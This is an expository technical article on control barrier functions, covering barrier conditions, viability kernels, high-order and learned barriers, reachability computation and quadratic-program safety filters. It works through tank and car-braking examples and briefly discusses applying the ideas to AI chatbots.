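# Control barrier functions as limits on the rate of irreversible loss in AI systems

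## What a control barrier function limits, and what makes a loss irreversible

Control engineers use a control barrier function to keep a system out of states that must never occur. The function measures the remaining safety margin, and a rule limits how fast that margin may shrink. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, must shrink more slowly as it gets small, and may not shrink at all once it reaches zero. Engineers developed the method in its present form in the 2010s, mostly for cars, drones and walking robots. Researchers have since begun to apply it to AI systems, which can also make mistakes that nobody can undo.

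### State, input and safe set

Control theory describes a system by its state, x, the list of quantities that matter at a given moment. For a car these might be position and speed. The input, u, is whatever a controller can do about them, such as pressing the brake. Most work on barrier functions assumes that the state changes according to

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

Here f(x) is the drift, or how the state changes when the controller does nothing, and g(x) gives the direction and strength of the input's effect.

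Suppose a tank supplies a village and must never hold less than 100 litres, because below that level the pump sucks in air and burns out. The state is the volume x, in litres. A spring adds a fixed 5 litres a minute and an operator draws off u litres a minute, so dx/dt = 5 − u. The natural barrier function is h(x) = x − 100, the number of litres to spare. The safe set is all the states where h(x) ≥ 0, meaning the tank holds at least 100 litres.

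The operator wants a tank that starts in the safe set to stay there for good. Mathematicians call this property forward invariance, and *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, uses it as the definition of safety.

### The barrier condition

One way to get forward invariance is to never let the margin fall, so that dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere. But the operator could then never draw more than the spring supplies, even from a full tank. The rule could instead apply only at the edge, where h = 0. In the 1940s the mathematician Mitio Nagumo proved that this is enough (given some smoothness), since a state that moves continuously can leave the set only by crossing its edge. In practice, though, it is a poor rule to build a controller on. The dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains that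 the rule constrains the input only on a vanishingly thin set of states and lets the system reach the edge at full speed. The operator could leave the tap wide open until the last spare litre was gone and would then have to close it instantly.

The barrier condition sits between these extremes:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The function α is continuous and strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0, so the permitted rate of decrease shrinks as the margin shrinks and reaches zero when the margin does. The usual choice is α(h) = k·h, where the constant k is the decay rate. With k = 0.1 per minute, the tank's condition is u ≤ 5 + 0.1(x − 100). At 1,100 litres the operator may draw up to 105 litres a minute. The limit falls to 15 litres a minute at 200 litres, and to 5 at 100 litres, which equals the inflow from the spring.

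A barrier function is a control barrier function only if, at every state in the region considered, at least one allowed input satisfies the condition. The tank easily meets this requirement because the operator can always shut the tap. It is harder to meet for a heavy vehicle with weak brakes, which may be unable to brake hard enough.

With α(h) = k·h a short calculation shows how much margin must survive. Multiply h by exp(kt) and differentiate the product over time. The result is exp(kt)·(dh/dt + k·h), and the barrier condition says precisely that the bracket is never negative. So the product never drops below its starting value h(0), which means that

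h(t) ≥ h(0)·exp(−kt)

If the operator starts with 1,000 litres to spare and always draws the maximum, 368 are left after ten minutes, about 50 after half an hour and 2.5 after an hour. The margin shrinks exponentially, so it approaches zero but never reaches it. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) treats staying above zero at any finite time as what makes h a barrier. Whether h does so depends on α. With α(h) = √h, the margin can reach zero at time 2√h(0), although it still cannot go below.

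The bound guarantees only that the margin stays positive, so the margin can shrink to any small amount, such as two and a half litres. A village that needs a larger reserve has to build it into h, for instance by defining h so that it equals zero at 300 litres.

Computers act in steps, and for them the condition takes the form

h(next) ≥ r·h(now)

where r, the retained fraction, lies between 0 and 1. After n steps at least rⁿ of the original margin remains. Much of the literature writes the fraction as 1 − γ, as does *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026), where a smaller γ forces a slower decay and keeps the state further from the edge. A step of length Δt under the decay rate k corresponds to r = exp(−k·Δt), so the tank's 0.1 per minute becomes a retained fraction of about 0.905 per one-minute step. Setting r = 0 asks only that the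 next state be safe, and allows the whole margin to go in one move. Setting r = 1 brings back the rule that the margin may never fall.

In one sense, the condition excludes nothing that would have been safe. Ames, Coogan and colleagues give a theorem that if any controller can keep the system inside a closed and bounded set, then h satisfies the barrier condition there for some α. But the theorem does not guarantee this for the k a designer chose. A small k rules out many harmless actions in exchange for a gentle approach to the edge.

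### Which rate the condition limits

The rate limit applies to how fast the margin h shrinks, not to how fast the system moves. By the chain rule, dh/dt is the gradient of h multiplied by dx/dt, so only the part of the motion that reduces h counts. A car may drive past a wall at any speed, provided it is not getting closer to the wall, and the village may refill its tank as fast as it likes.

The condition also does not limit how abruptly the input changes. The operator with 1,000 litres to spare may turn the tap from nothing to 105 litres a minute instantly. Engineers sometimes cap how fast a valve or motor command can change, but that is a separate constraint with a different purpose, and a system can satisfy it while running its margin down to zero.

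The parameter k limits the fraction of the remaining margin that the system may use up per unit of time. If h leaves out a quantity that matters, the condition does not limit how fast the system loses that quantity.

### Where the method came from

Nagumo's theorem concerned systems without a controller. Interest revived in the 2000s, when engineers wanted to verify systems that mix continuous change with sudden switches, such as a heater driven by a thermostat. In 2004 Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced barrier certificates for this purpose. A barrier certificate is a function whose behaviour proves that no path from a given set of starting states can reach an unsafe set, so engineers don't have to compute each path. The term "barrier" came from optimisation, where a barrier function is a penalty that keeps a search out of forbidden regions.

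A certificate is used to check a finished design, but choosing actions requires a version with inputs. Peter Wieland and Frank Allgöwer published one in 2007 under the name "control barrier function". Their condition still required an input for which dh/dt ≥ 0, the rule under which the village could never draw its tank down. Aaron Ames, Jessy Grizzle and Paulo Tabuada relaxed it in a 2014 conference paper on adaptive cruise control, using a function that grows without limit as the system nears the edge. With Xiangru Xu, they then worked out the form dh/dt ≥ −α(h), which uses a function that falls to zero at the edge, in the longer journal paper published in 2017. As Ames, Coogan and colleagues point out, the special case dh/dt ≥ −h had already been used in viability theory, a branch of mathematics that studies which states a system can survive in.

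### Failure and the point of no return

The function h and the barrier condition are the same whether or not a loss can be repaired. If the tank drops below 100 litres and a cut-out stops the pump, the spring refills the tank and the village loses only an afternoon. If the pump burns out instead, the village loses the pump. Irreversibility depends on the dynamics outside the safe set, and describing it takes two further sets.

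The failure set contains the states that count as the loss. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) assumes that this set is absorbing, so a system that enters it never leaves. In *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019), a failed system likewise has no meaningful actions left, and someone would have to reset or replace it.

The other set, the viability kernel, contains every state from which at least one sequence of allowed actions avoids the failure set forever. Its boundary is the point of no return. A system outside the kernel may still look healthy, but it will fail within a finite time whatever the controller does.

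The dissertation on robot navigation works this out for a robot heading straight at a wall. At speed v, with a maximum braking deceleration of ū, the robot needs a distance of v²/(2ū) to stop. At 20 metres per second, with a maximum deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres. If the robot is 10 metres from the wall at that speed, a check for whether a collision has occurred would find none. But the collision became unavoidable 15 metres earlier, and even under full braking the robot will hit the wall in about half a second at more than 15 metres per second.

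A filter that steps in only at the failure set always acts too late, and the problem gets worse with speed because doubling the speed quadruples the stopping distance. Forbidding each single step into the failure set does not help either because, as Massiani and colleagues note, the system may reach a state from which every path leads there, making the rule impossible to obey.

In theory, a controller that steps in exactly at the edge of the kernel still steps in on time. Researchers who compute such sets often let a controller run freely until the margin is close to zero, then switch to the safest available action. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) calls this "least-restrictive" control and describes it as common practice. Under this scheme, the robot brakes fully from the last possible moment, so an error in the estimate of its speed or tyre grip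 can cause a crash. Limiting how fast the robot approaches the edge makes it brake earlier and more softly.

Heim and colleagues give an even smaller example that can be checked by hand. A spaceship hovers above the ground at one of four heights, numbered 1 to 4 from the top, and state 5 is the crash. Gravity gets stronger lower down, and in state 4 the thrusters are too weak to prevent a crash. States 1, 2 and 3 form the viability kernel. In state 3, the ship can hold its height forever, but only one action keeps it there, and no action takes it back up to state 1 or 2. The ship is safe in state 3 but has permanently lost access to the higher states. A barrier around the crash alone would not account for that loss, so some researchers replace the distance to failure with a measure of the options still open.

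The kernel apparently matters even when failure isn't final. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) also considers systems that can recover after failing, and notes that a system that has left the kernel can return only by passing through the failure set. For example, a firm that can no longer avoid bankruptcy may well trade again one day, but only after going bankrupt.

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, apply this idea to AI. For them, the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that actions which break no rule now can still lead to states from which catastrophe is unavoidable. In their hypothetical example, a chatbot helping a child heat some food says "Take a bowl." The sentence is harmless in itself, but harm follows several steps later if the child picks a metal bowl and puts it in the microwave. A chatbot that looked ahead would have specified a microwave-safe bowl.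 The analogy with the robot is strained here, because the robot's state is two numbers that instruments can measure, while the state in this example includes what the child believes and is about to do, which Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge the AI generally does not know. One can define a viability kernel for such a conversation, but nobody can yet determine its boundary.

Even for machines, the edge is seldom known exactly. The stopping distance can be calculated with school physics, but more complicated systems need numerical methods, most of which divide the space of states into a grid. According to *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025), a grid of finite resolution can yield a kernel that includes unsafe states.

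Control barrier functions are often valued because they can return a system to the safe set after noise or a modelling error pushes it out. When h is below zero, the barrier condition requires it to rise, so a controller that obeys the condition will drive the system back. Ames, Coogan and colleagues stress how useful this is in practice. With an irreversible loss, it helps only if the edge of the safe set lies some way short of the point of no return, so that a system that slips out is still viable. Past that point, the controller has no input that would bring the system back.

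If the safe set of a valid control barrier function contains no failed states, it lies inside the viability kernel and is usually smaller. The robot's distance to the wall doesn't work as a control barrier function, because when the robot is 10 metres away and approaching at 20 metres per second, the distance is positive but a crash is certain. A margin that works has to subtract the braking distance, so that it reaches zero while the robot can still stop.

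## Turning a loss into a barrier function

To build a barrier function, a designer defines the failure set, chooses the state variables, proposes a candidate for h, and then checks that at every state in the safe set some allowed input satisfies the barrier condition. The check is the hard part, and a function that looks like a sensible measure of safety can still fail it. If it does, forward invariance is not guaranteed.

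### Candidates and valid functions

One example is a car driving straight at a wall. The failure set contains every state in which the car has hit the wall. The state consists of the distance to the wall, d, and the speed towards it, v. Both are needed to tell whether a crash is coming, since a car 10 metres from the wall may be parked or moving at 20 metres per second. The input u is the car's acceleration, so d shrinks at the rate v and v changes at the rate u. The brakes can slow the car at a rate of at most a, so u cannot go below −a. The calculations below use a = 5 metres per second squared.

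In *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Tonkens and Herbert (2022) call a smooth function h a candidate if it is positive inside the chosen safe set and zero on its edge. For h to be a valid control barrier function, every state in the set must also have an allowed input that satisfies the barrier condition, and the set must lie inside the viability kernel. Until h meets these requirements, it is "merely a constraint function", as Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar (2025) put it in *Braking within Barriers*, and its sign shows only whether the present state is acceptable.

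### The car and the wall

If the barrier function is the distance itself, h = d, the input u does not appear in the barrier condition. Since dh/dt = −v, the condition is −v ≥ −k·d, or v ≤ k·d. At a distance of 50 metres, with k = 0.1 per second, the speed must be at most 5 metres per second. A driver travelling at 20 metres per second cannot meet this condition immediately, because braking takes time to change the speed and, through it, the distance.

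The candidate's second fault, which also ruled it out for the robot, is that the distance can still be positive when a crash is certain.

Both faults disappear if the designer subtracts the stopping distance:

h = d − v²/(2a)

A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers v²/(2a). At 20 metres per second, with a equal to 5 metres per second squared, the car stops in 4 seconds and covers 40 metres. If the wall is 50 metres away, h is 10 metres, the distance left after an emergency stop.

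The chain rule gives

dh/dt = −v − (v/a)·u

and now the input does appear. Under full braking u = −a, the two terms cancel, and dh/dt = 0. Full braking therefore always holds h constant, whatever the speed and distance. After two seconds of it, the car is 20 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second. It needs 10 metres to stop, so h is still 10 metres. When it comes to rest it is 10 metres from the wall.

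Inside the safe set, the right-hand side of the barrier condition, −k·h, is zero or negative, so a rate of zero satisfies it. Full braking gives that rate and is allowed at every state in the safe set, so the function is valid for every k. In this example the safe set is also the viability kernel, because a car with h below zero cannot stop in time.

Gentler inputs use up the margin. If the driver only coasts, h falls at 20 metres per second and the 10-metre margin is gone in half a second. Braking at half strength halves that rate. A safety filter calculates how hard the car must brake at a given moment, which depends on k.

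The formula applies only while the car moves towards the wall. Because v is squared, a car backing away quickly would also count as in danger. For a retreating car, the distance alone is enough.

### When the input acts with a delay

Control engineers describe the first fault of h = d by its relative degree, which *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (Xiao and Belta, 2019) defines as the number of times one must differentiate a function before the input appears. The distance d has relative degree two because the input u appears only in its second derivative. The stopping-distance function has relative degree one while the car is moving. Relative degree two is the usual case for robots because most of their safety limits concern positions, while motors and brakes produce forces.

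High-order control barrier functions deal with this by applying the barrier condition twice. Start with h = d and define a second function from the condition it is supposed to satisfy:

h₁ = dh/dt + k₁·h = k₁·d − v

If h₁ stays at or above zero, then d satisfies its own barrier condition and stays at or above zero too. And h₁ contains the speed, which the input changes directly. Imposing the barrier condition on h₁ with a second rate k₂ gives

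u ≤ k₁k₂·d − (k₁ + k₂)·v

Xiao and Belta prove that this works for any relative degree, with one added function for each extra derivative. The guarantee covers only states where all the functions in the chain start at or above zero, as *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) also stresses. For the car, this means v ≤ k₁·d at the start, so if it starts 50 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, k₁ must be at least 0.4 per second. If the car is already touching the wall and still moving forward, no value of k₁ satisfies this condition.

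If the designer sets both rates to 0.4, the rule requires u ≤ 8 − 16 = −8 metres per second squared, but the brakes can deliver only 5. If both rates are 1, the rule lets a car at a steady 20 metres per second continue without braking until it is 40 metres away, which is exactly the point of no return. The rule then requires braking that starts gently and rises to about 7.4 metres per second squared, again more than the brakes can deliver. The car could have stopped with 10 metres to spare, but the rule does not account for this because it does not contain the braking limit a.

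Xiao and Belta's remedy is to scale the rates down with a penalty factor until the required braking is within the car's limit. They simulated a 1,650-kilogram car travelling at 20 metres per second, 100 metres behind another travelling at 13.89 metres per second, with a minimum gap of 10 metres and braking limited to 0.4 times gravity. A penalty of 1 was small enough with linear functions α, but quadratic ones needed 0.02. After 20 seconds, the car with linear functions was within half a millimetre of the minimum gap, while the one with quadratic functions was still 13 metres short of it. A penalty that works for this encounter may not work for a faster one, and lowering it also shrinks the set of states from which the guarantee holds.

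A subtler failure occurs when the input loses its effect at particular states. *Rectified Control Barrier Functions for High-Order Safety Constraints* (Ong, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an object that must stay between −1 and +1 on a line, with h = 1 − x². In the second derivative of h, the force on the object is multiplied by −2x, which is zero at the centre, the point furthest from both ends. If the object crosses the centre fast enough, no force satisfies the high-order condition there, and the computed command grows without limit as the object approaches. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) contains a similar case, in which no choice of the functions α makes the candidate valid.

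Ong and colleagues fix this by applying the second condition only where it is needed. Their rectified function equals the original h wherever h satisfies its barrier condition without relying on the input, and subtracts a penalty from h elsewhere. For the car, one version equals d while v ≤ k·d, and d − c·(v − k·d)² above that speed. With c = 1/(2a), it approaches the stopping-distance function as k approaches zero. The rectified function is an ordinary control barrier function, so known results about robustness and return to the safe set apply to it, which is often not true of high-order functions. However, the proof allows inputs of any size, so it does not show whether real brakes can deliver them.

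### Limits on the input

If inputs were unbounded, a designer could check validity by examining only the states where the input has no effect on h and confirming that the system's own drift satisfies the barrier condition there. For the stopping-distance function, those are the states with v = 0, where h isn't changing anyway. When inputs are limited, the designer must check at every state in the safe set whether the strongest allowed input is enough to satisfy the condition, and many plausible candidate functions fail this check.

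The two-second rule that drivers learn can be written as a candidate barrier function, h = d − 2v, where d is distance and v is speed. Ames, Coogan and colleagues use a function of this form for cruise control, with d measured to the vehicle ahead. For a car approaching a wall, h changes at the rate −v − 2u, where u is the car's acceleration. The input u appears directly in this rate, so h would be valid if braking were unlimited. If braking is limited to 5 metres per second squared, the highest achievable rate is 10 − v. This rate must not be negative at the edge of the safe set, so the candidate works only up to 10 metres per second.

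| Speed (m/s) | Distance the two-second rule requires (m) | Distance the car needs to stop (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 15 | 30 | 22.5 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 |
| 30 | 60 | 90 |

At 5 metres per second, the rule forbids much that would be harmless. At 15 metres per second, a car on the edge of the rule's safe set will leave that set even under full braking, although it will stop in time. At 30 metres per second, the safe set includes cars that are certain to crash. Tonkens and Herbert show a candidate that is likewise too cautious at low speed and unsafe at high speed. The two-second rule could be a valid barrier function for a car that physically cannot exceed 10 metres per second, because validity depends on the region of states as well as on the formula.

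At some states, a controller has no action that satisfies both the barrier condition and the input limit, even though each allows some actions on its own. Beaver (2024) calls this the constraint compatibility problem in *Optimal Control Barrier Functions*.

The limit can also move. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs 67 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. At 50 metres from the wall, h is then about −17 metres, so the car can no longer stop in time. The dry-road formula gave 10 metres to spare at the same position and speed.

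Gacsi and colleagues study a harder version, in which a car brakes with its left wheels on one surface and its right wheels on another. Braking each wheel as hard as its grip allows gives the shortest stop, but the uneven forces twist the car and may spin it. Braking both sides equally keeps the car straight but lengthens the stop. Their failure set is excessive sideways slip and rotation, and the brakes that must prevent these have limits that differ from wheel to wheel. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, where the designer wants the car to stay, from the safe set, where the available forces can keep it. They then find a smaller set where the brakes can keep the car and test the controller in simulation. A paper from March 2026, *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions*, still calls it "notoriously challenging" to verify a barrier function under tight input limits.

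### Deriving a valid function

The stopping-distance function came from school physics, and for simple machines, derivation by hand remains the best method. It takes almost no computing power, and anyone can check the result. But it needs someone who understands the system well enough to guess the right form of the function, and it has to be repeated for each new system. A handmade function also tends to be more cautious than necessary, so it rules out some safe actions.

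Beaver generalises the physics into a method for building a barrier function that respects the input limit and leaves the controller as many actions as possible. For a system of relative degree two, Beaver takes the path on which the system brakes as hard as it can and comes to rest at the boundary of the failure set. The states along that path form the boundary of the largest possible safe set. For the car, this gives v ≤ √(2a·d), which is the stopping-distance condition rearranged. At 50 metres, it allows a speed of up to 22.4 metres per second.

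The recipe also explains why the linear high-order rule fitted so badly. That rule caps the speed at k₁·d, which is a straight line, but the true limit follows a square root. In Beaver's cruise-control simulation, the linear rule made the car brake earlier than necessary, which Beaver regards as a defect. If the passengers want gentle braking, the designer should specify it explicitly.

Early braking looks more like an advantage when the loss is permanent, because Beaver's function, like least-restrictive control, intervenes only at the last possible moment. If the brakes turn out 10 per cent weaker than assumed, a car that starts to brake 40 metres out at 20 metres per second hits the wall at about 6 metres per second. A designer can guard against this by setting a, the braking deceleration in h, below what the brakes normally deliver. Beaver's cruise-control example also assumes that the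 car in front holds a constant speed, and the guarantee lapses if that car brakes. The proofs cover only relative degrees one and two.

A computer can also search for h among polynomials. A polynomial written as a sum of squares can't be negative anywhere, so if a program can write the slack in the barrier condition in that form, it has verified the condition at infinitely many states at once. In the search that Ames, Coogan and colleagues describe, the unknowns multiply one another, which standard solvers can't handle, so the program fixes some of them, solves for the rest, and alternates. The equations of motion must be polynomials too. When they aren't, *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) replaces them with polynomial approximations. A proof about an approximation applies to the real machine only if someone also bounds the error.

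### Computing the viability kernel

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability needs no guess about the form of h. It computes the viability kernel numerically from the equations of motion, the input limits and a function ℓ that measures the distance to the failure set. For the car, ℓ = d. The method assigns to each state a value:

V(x) = the largest achievable value of the smallest ℓ along the path

So V is the closest the system will come to failure if the controller does its best from now on. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable. A car driving at a wall does best by braking fully, and it is closest to the wall when it stops, so the general method gives V = d − v²/(2a), the same formula derived by hand.

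To compute V, a program lays a grid over the states, sets V = ℓ, and works backwards in small time steps. At each grid point it takes the smaller of the present ℓ and the highest V that any allowed input can reach one step later. At first, V is negative only for cars about to touch the wall. The doomed region grows with each pass until it reaches the curve where the car's distance to the wall equals its stopping distance. If the system faces disturbances such as gusts of wind, the program assumes the worst possible disturbance at each step.

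The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points for each variable, the car's two variables need 10,000 points and a system with six variables needs a trillion. A drone's position, velocity, orientation and spin make twelve variables, which would need 10²⁴ points. Tonkens and Herbert typically keep to models with six variables or fewer, and find that memory limits them more than computing speed. Symmetries in a system can reduce the computation. *Leveraging Equivariances and Symmetries in the Control Barrier Function Synthesis* (2025) computes a barrier function on one patch of states, then slides the patch along the boundary of the constraint and copies the values. It applies this to a simple model of a steered vehicle.

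Wherever V is smooth, it satisfies the barrier condition for every k, because the best available input keeps V from falling. But V can have kinks where it has no derivative, and the standard definition of a control barrier function requires one.

### The decay rate as a discount factor

Nothing in the computation of V involves the decay rate k. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* builds it in by giving the margin a weight that grows with time. The control barrier-value function is

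B(x) = the largest achievable value of the smallest exp(k·s)·ℓ(s) along the path

where ℓ(s) is the margin s seconds from now. To see what this means, recall that under the barrier condition the margin must stay above h(0)·exp(−k·t). If exp(k·s)·ℓ(s) never drops below B, then ℓ(s) never drops below B·exp(−k·s). So B is the largest starting value for which the system can keep its actual margin above an exponential floor that decays at the rate k.

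For the car at 50 metres and 20 metres per second, k = 0 gives B = 10 metres, the same as V. With k = 0.1 per second, B is about 14.8 metres. With k = 1, B is the full 50 metres, because a floor that decays this fast stays below the car's distance throughout an emergency stop. At 40 metres from the wall, the point of no return, all three values are zero. Multiplying a margin by a positive weight can't change its sign, so over a given time horizon every k yields the same safe set, the viability kernel for that horizon, and k affects only how steeply the function falls towards the edge of that set.

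The rate k works like a discount factor, which economists and machine-learning researchers use to scale down future gains relative to present ones. Here the weight rises with time, so it is a discount only when one looks back from the future. This difference in direction matters, and *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors in Reachability Analysis* (Choi, Lee et al., 2023) compares the possible formulations over an unlimited time horizon.

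| Formulation | Yields the barrier condition | Bounded | Continuous | Equation has one solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future margins shrunk by exp(−kt) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| No weight (V above) | no | yes | no | no |
| Future margins magnified by exp(kt) (B above) | yes | no | no | no |
| Forward reachability, with discount | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The ordinary discount, which gives later times less weight, is the easiest to compute with, but it leads to the condition dV/dt ≥ +k·V, which would require the margin to grow. Giving later times more weight corrects the sign, but if a system fails and never recovers, the growing weight can drive its value to minus infinity. The function therefore drops abruptly at the edge of the kernel.

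Choi and colleagues avoid a discontinuous value function by choosing a set of starting states and looking for all the states that no path can reach without first passing through that set. The resulting value function satisfies the barrier condition and is bounded and continuous, although it can have kinks. They prove that any smooth function satisfying a one-sided version of the value function's equation is a valid control barrier function, so a designer can search for a smooth approximation without finding the exact solution.

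A function computed this way, with the input limits and k built in, has an allowed input at every state of its safe set, apart from grid errors and possible problems at the kinks. Tonkens and Herbert show that the guarantee still holds if the system runs with a larger decay rate than the one used to compute the function. Engineers can therefore do the demanding computation once, with k = 0, and tune k afterwards.

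### Refining a guess and learning from data

Reachability normally starts from ℓ, without using what a designer already knows. Tonkens and Herbert's method, RefineCBF, starts the same backward computation from a candidate function, which could be a rough rule such as the two-second gap. They prove that each pass leaves the function at least as safe as before, and that the function is valid once it stops changing. The method can repair a candidate that permits crashes, enlarge the safe set of one that is too cautious, or adapt a valid function to new conditions such as stronger wind. In their simulations it often converged faster than starting from ℓ. A vehicle could therefore keep refining its barrier function while in use. Until the function converges, though, it is only guaranteed to be no worse than before, and it may still allow states from which a loss is unavoidable. The method also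 uses a grid, so it has the same limit on the number of variables.

For systems with more variables, researchers often fit h to data, usually with a neural network. They train it on sampled states and penalise it wherever the barrier condition fails. This scales far better than a grid but doesn't guarantee a valid barrier. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) calls the trained function a candidate, because the condition may hold at every sampled state but fail between them. Training is also difficult because the condition has to hold only inside the safe set, which depends on h. Since h is still changing during training, nobody knows in advance which states to test.

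In the paper, the researchers alternate between fitting the function and checking it. A verification program searches the whole region for a state that breaks the condition. If it finds one, the researchers add that state to the data and fit again. If it proves that none exists, the function is valid. This proof does not depend on how well the function fits the data. Without such a search, a learned barrier is only a candidate, however well it performs on its samples, and its errors need separate testing.

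## Enforcing the rate limit with a safety filter

Many inputs usually satisfy the barrier condition, and a safety filter picks the one closest to the input the nominal controller proposed. The nominal controller may be a human driver, a route planner or a neural network, and it does not need to use h. If its proposal already satisfies the barrier condition, the filter passes it on unchanged.

### The quadratic program

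At every moment the filter solves an optimisation problem:

minimise |u − u_nom|² over the allowed inputs u, subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here u_nom is the nominal controller's proposal. For dynamics of the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, the chain rule splits the rate of change of h into two parts:

dh/dt = m(x) + c(x)·u

The number m is the rate at which h changes if the controller does nothing, and c lists how strongly each component of the input affects h. Both may depend on the state in complicated ways, but the state is known when the filter does the calculation, so m, c and α(h) are known too and only u is left to find. The barrier condition is therefore a linear inequality in u. Limits such as a maximum braking force are usually linear too. An optimisation with a squared objective and linear constraints is a quadratic program, and standard software solves small ones in well under a millisecond.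 If u entered the dynamics as u² or sin u, the condition would no longer be linear and the problem would be harder.

With one barrier condition and no other limits, the answer is a formula. As Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Critical Control using Optimal-decay Control Barrier Function with Guaranteed Point-wise Feasibility*, point out, the acceptable inputs form a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. The shortest way from an unacceptable proposal to that boundary runs at right angles to it, along c. Let s be the amount by which the proposal satisfies the condition:

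s = m + c·u_nom + α(h)

If s is negative, the filter adds some multiple λ of c to the proposal. This raises dh/dt by λ|c|², which makes up the shortfall exactly when λ = −s/|c|². So

u = u_nom + (max(0, −s)/|c|²)·c

When the car has 10 metres of margin at 20 metres per second, with h = d − v²/(2a) and a = 5 metres per second squared, m = −v = −20 and c = −v/a = −4. If the driver is coasting and k is 0.5 per second, s = −20 + 0.5 × 10 = −15. The filter's input is then (15/16) × (−4) = −3.75, so the car brakes at 3.75 metres per second squared.

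The division by |c|² is what lets the command grow without limit near states where the input has no effect on h.

### What the decay rate changes

For the car, the barrier condition rearranges to

u ≤ a(k·h/v − 1)

A coasting car uses up its margin at v metres per second, so the margin would last h/v seconds. The formula allows coasting as long as that time is at least 1/k, so 1/k is a warning time. With k = 0.5, the filter starts to brake when coasting would use up the margin within two seconds, and with k = 2, within half a second.

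The table applies this to a driver who would keep going at 20 metres per second. The last column comes from following the car all the way to the wall with the filter controlling the brakes.

| k (per second) | Braking required at 50 m and 20 m/s (m/s²) | Distance from the wall at which braking starts (m) | Hardest braking on the way (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.75 | 80 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 60 | 4.7 |
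| 2 | 0 | 50 | 5.0 |

At 50 metres the smallest k requires the most braking. A car that had driven under k = 0.5 from the start would have slowed down long before that point, so the 3.75 applies to a car that gets there some other way, for instance when the obstacle is a lorry that has just pulled out. Over a whole approach, a small k makes the car brake early and never very hard, while a large k makes it brake late and at nearly full force.

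This matters if the brakes are weaker than the designer assumed. Suppose they can deliver only 4.5 metres per second squared, the same 10 per cent shortfall that caused a crash when the car braked at the last moment. With k = 2 the car still hits the wall at about 4 metres per second, and with k = 1 at just over 1 metre per second. With k = 0.5 it stops in time, because the filter never requires more than 3.7 metres per second squared of braking. However, the car has to start slowing down 80 metres from the wall, when it could have continued at full speed for another 40 metres.

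So α is arguably the main design decision once h is fixed. It need not be linear. *SC3BF* (2026), a method for steering robots around moving obstacles, also tests an allowance that grows as the distance to the power 1.2.

### When the choice of rate makes the program unsolvable

The stopping-distance function is valid for every k, so its designer can choose k for comfort and for protection against errors. If a function is only a candidate, k also affects whether the quadratic program has a solution, and researchers seem to disagree about whether a larger k helps. Zeng and colleagues trace unsolvable programs to a decay rate that is too small. Kim (2026) warns that a large rate makes the condition harder to satisfy in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, a critical review of how robotics researchers use the method.

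The two-second rule, h = d − 2v, shows that both are right. At 20 metres per second, h falls by 10 metres per second even under full braking. With 15 metres of margin, k = 0.5 permits a fall of only 7.5, so no input is acceptable, while k = 1 permits 15 and the program has a solution. At a given state, a larger k therefore loosens the constraint. But k also influences which states the car reaches. If the car cruises towards the wall from far away, k = 0.5 requires at most 3.7 metres per second squared of braking, k = 1 requires exactly the 5 available, and k = 2 requires 6.3, which is more than the brakes can deliver. *TTCBF* (2026) likewise warns that a choice of α can be too cautious or too aggressive for the program to stay solvable.

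Kim measured the second effect by simulating a disc-shaped robot that had to cross a field of ten round obstacles. The robot could accelerate at up to 5 metres per second squared and used a high-order barrier function with two equal rates. With both rates at 1 or 2, none of the 100 trials in any setting ended in a collision. With both at 5, between 50 and 82 per cent of trials ended in one, depending on the robot's top speed. Kim recorded an unsolvable program in at most 8 per cent of the trials in any setting, so an engineer who watched only for solver failures would have missed most of the collisions. Kim stresses that zero collisions do not prove the low rates valid.

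The same experiment included a robot whose velocity the controller sets directly, so that it can stop instantly. It never collided under any rate, or under a crude rule that only forbade the next step from ending in an obstacle. The robot with inertia collided in 87 to 93 per cent of trials under a comparable crude rule. The lack of collisions by the robot that can stop instantly is therefore weak evidence that the filter works.

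### Letting the filter set the rate

Choosing one k that suits every state is hard, so some filters choose the rate themselves. An optimal-decay control barrier function replaces the barrier condition with

dh/dt ≥ −ω·α(h)

and the program now picks the multiplier ω as well as the input u. The designer sets a preferred value, usually 1, and a price p for deviating from it, which the program adds to its objective as p(ω − 1)².

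In the car example with k = 0.5, a high penalty of p = 100 on changing ω leaves the braking almost unchanged, at 3.7 metres per second squared. With p = 1 the filter brakes at only 1.5, because raising ω to 2.8 is penalised less than braking harder. As h approaches zero, so does α(h), and changing ω has less effect. At h = 0 the filter brakes as hard as it would with any fixed k.

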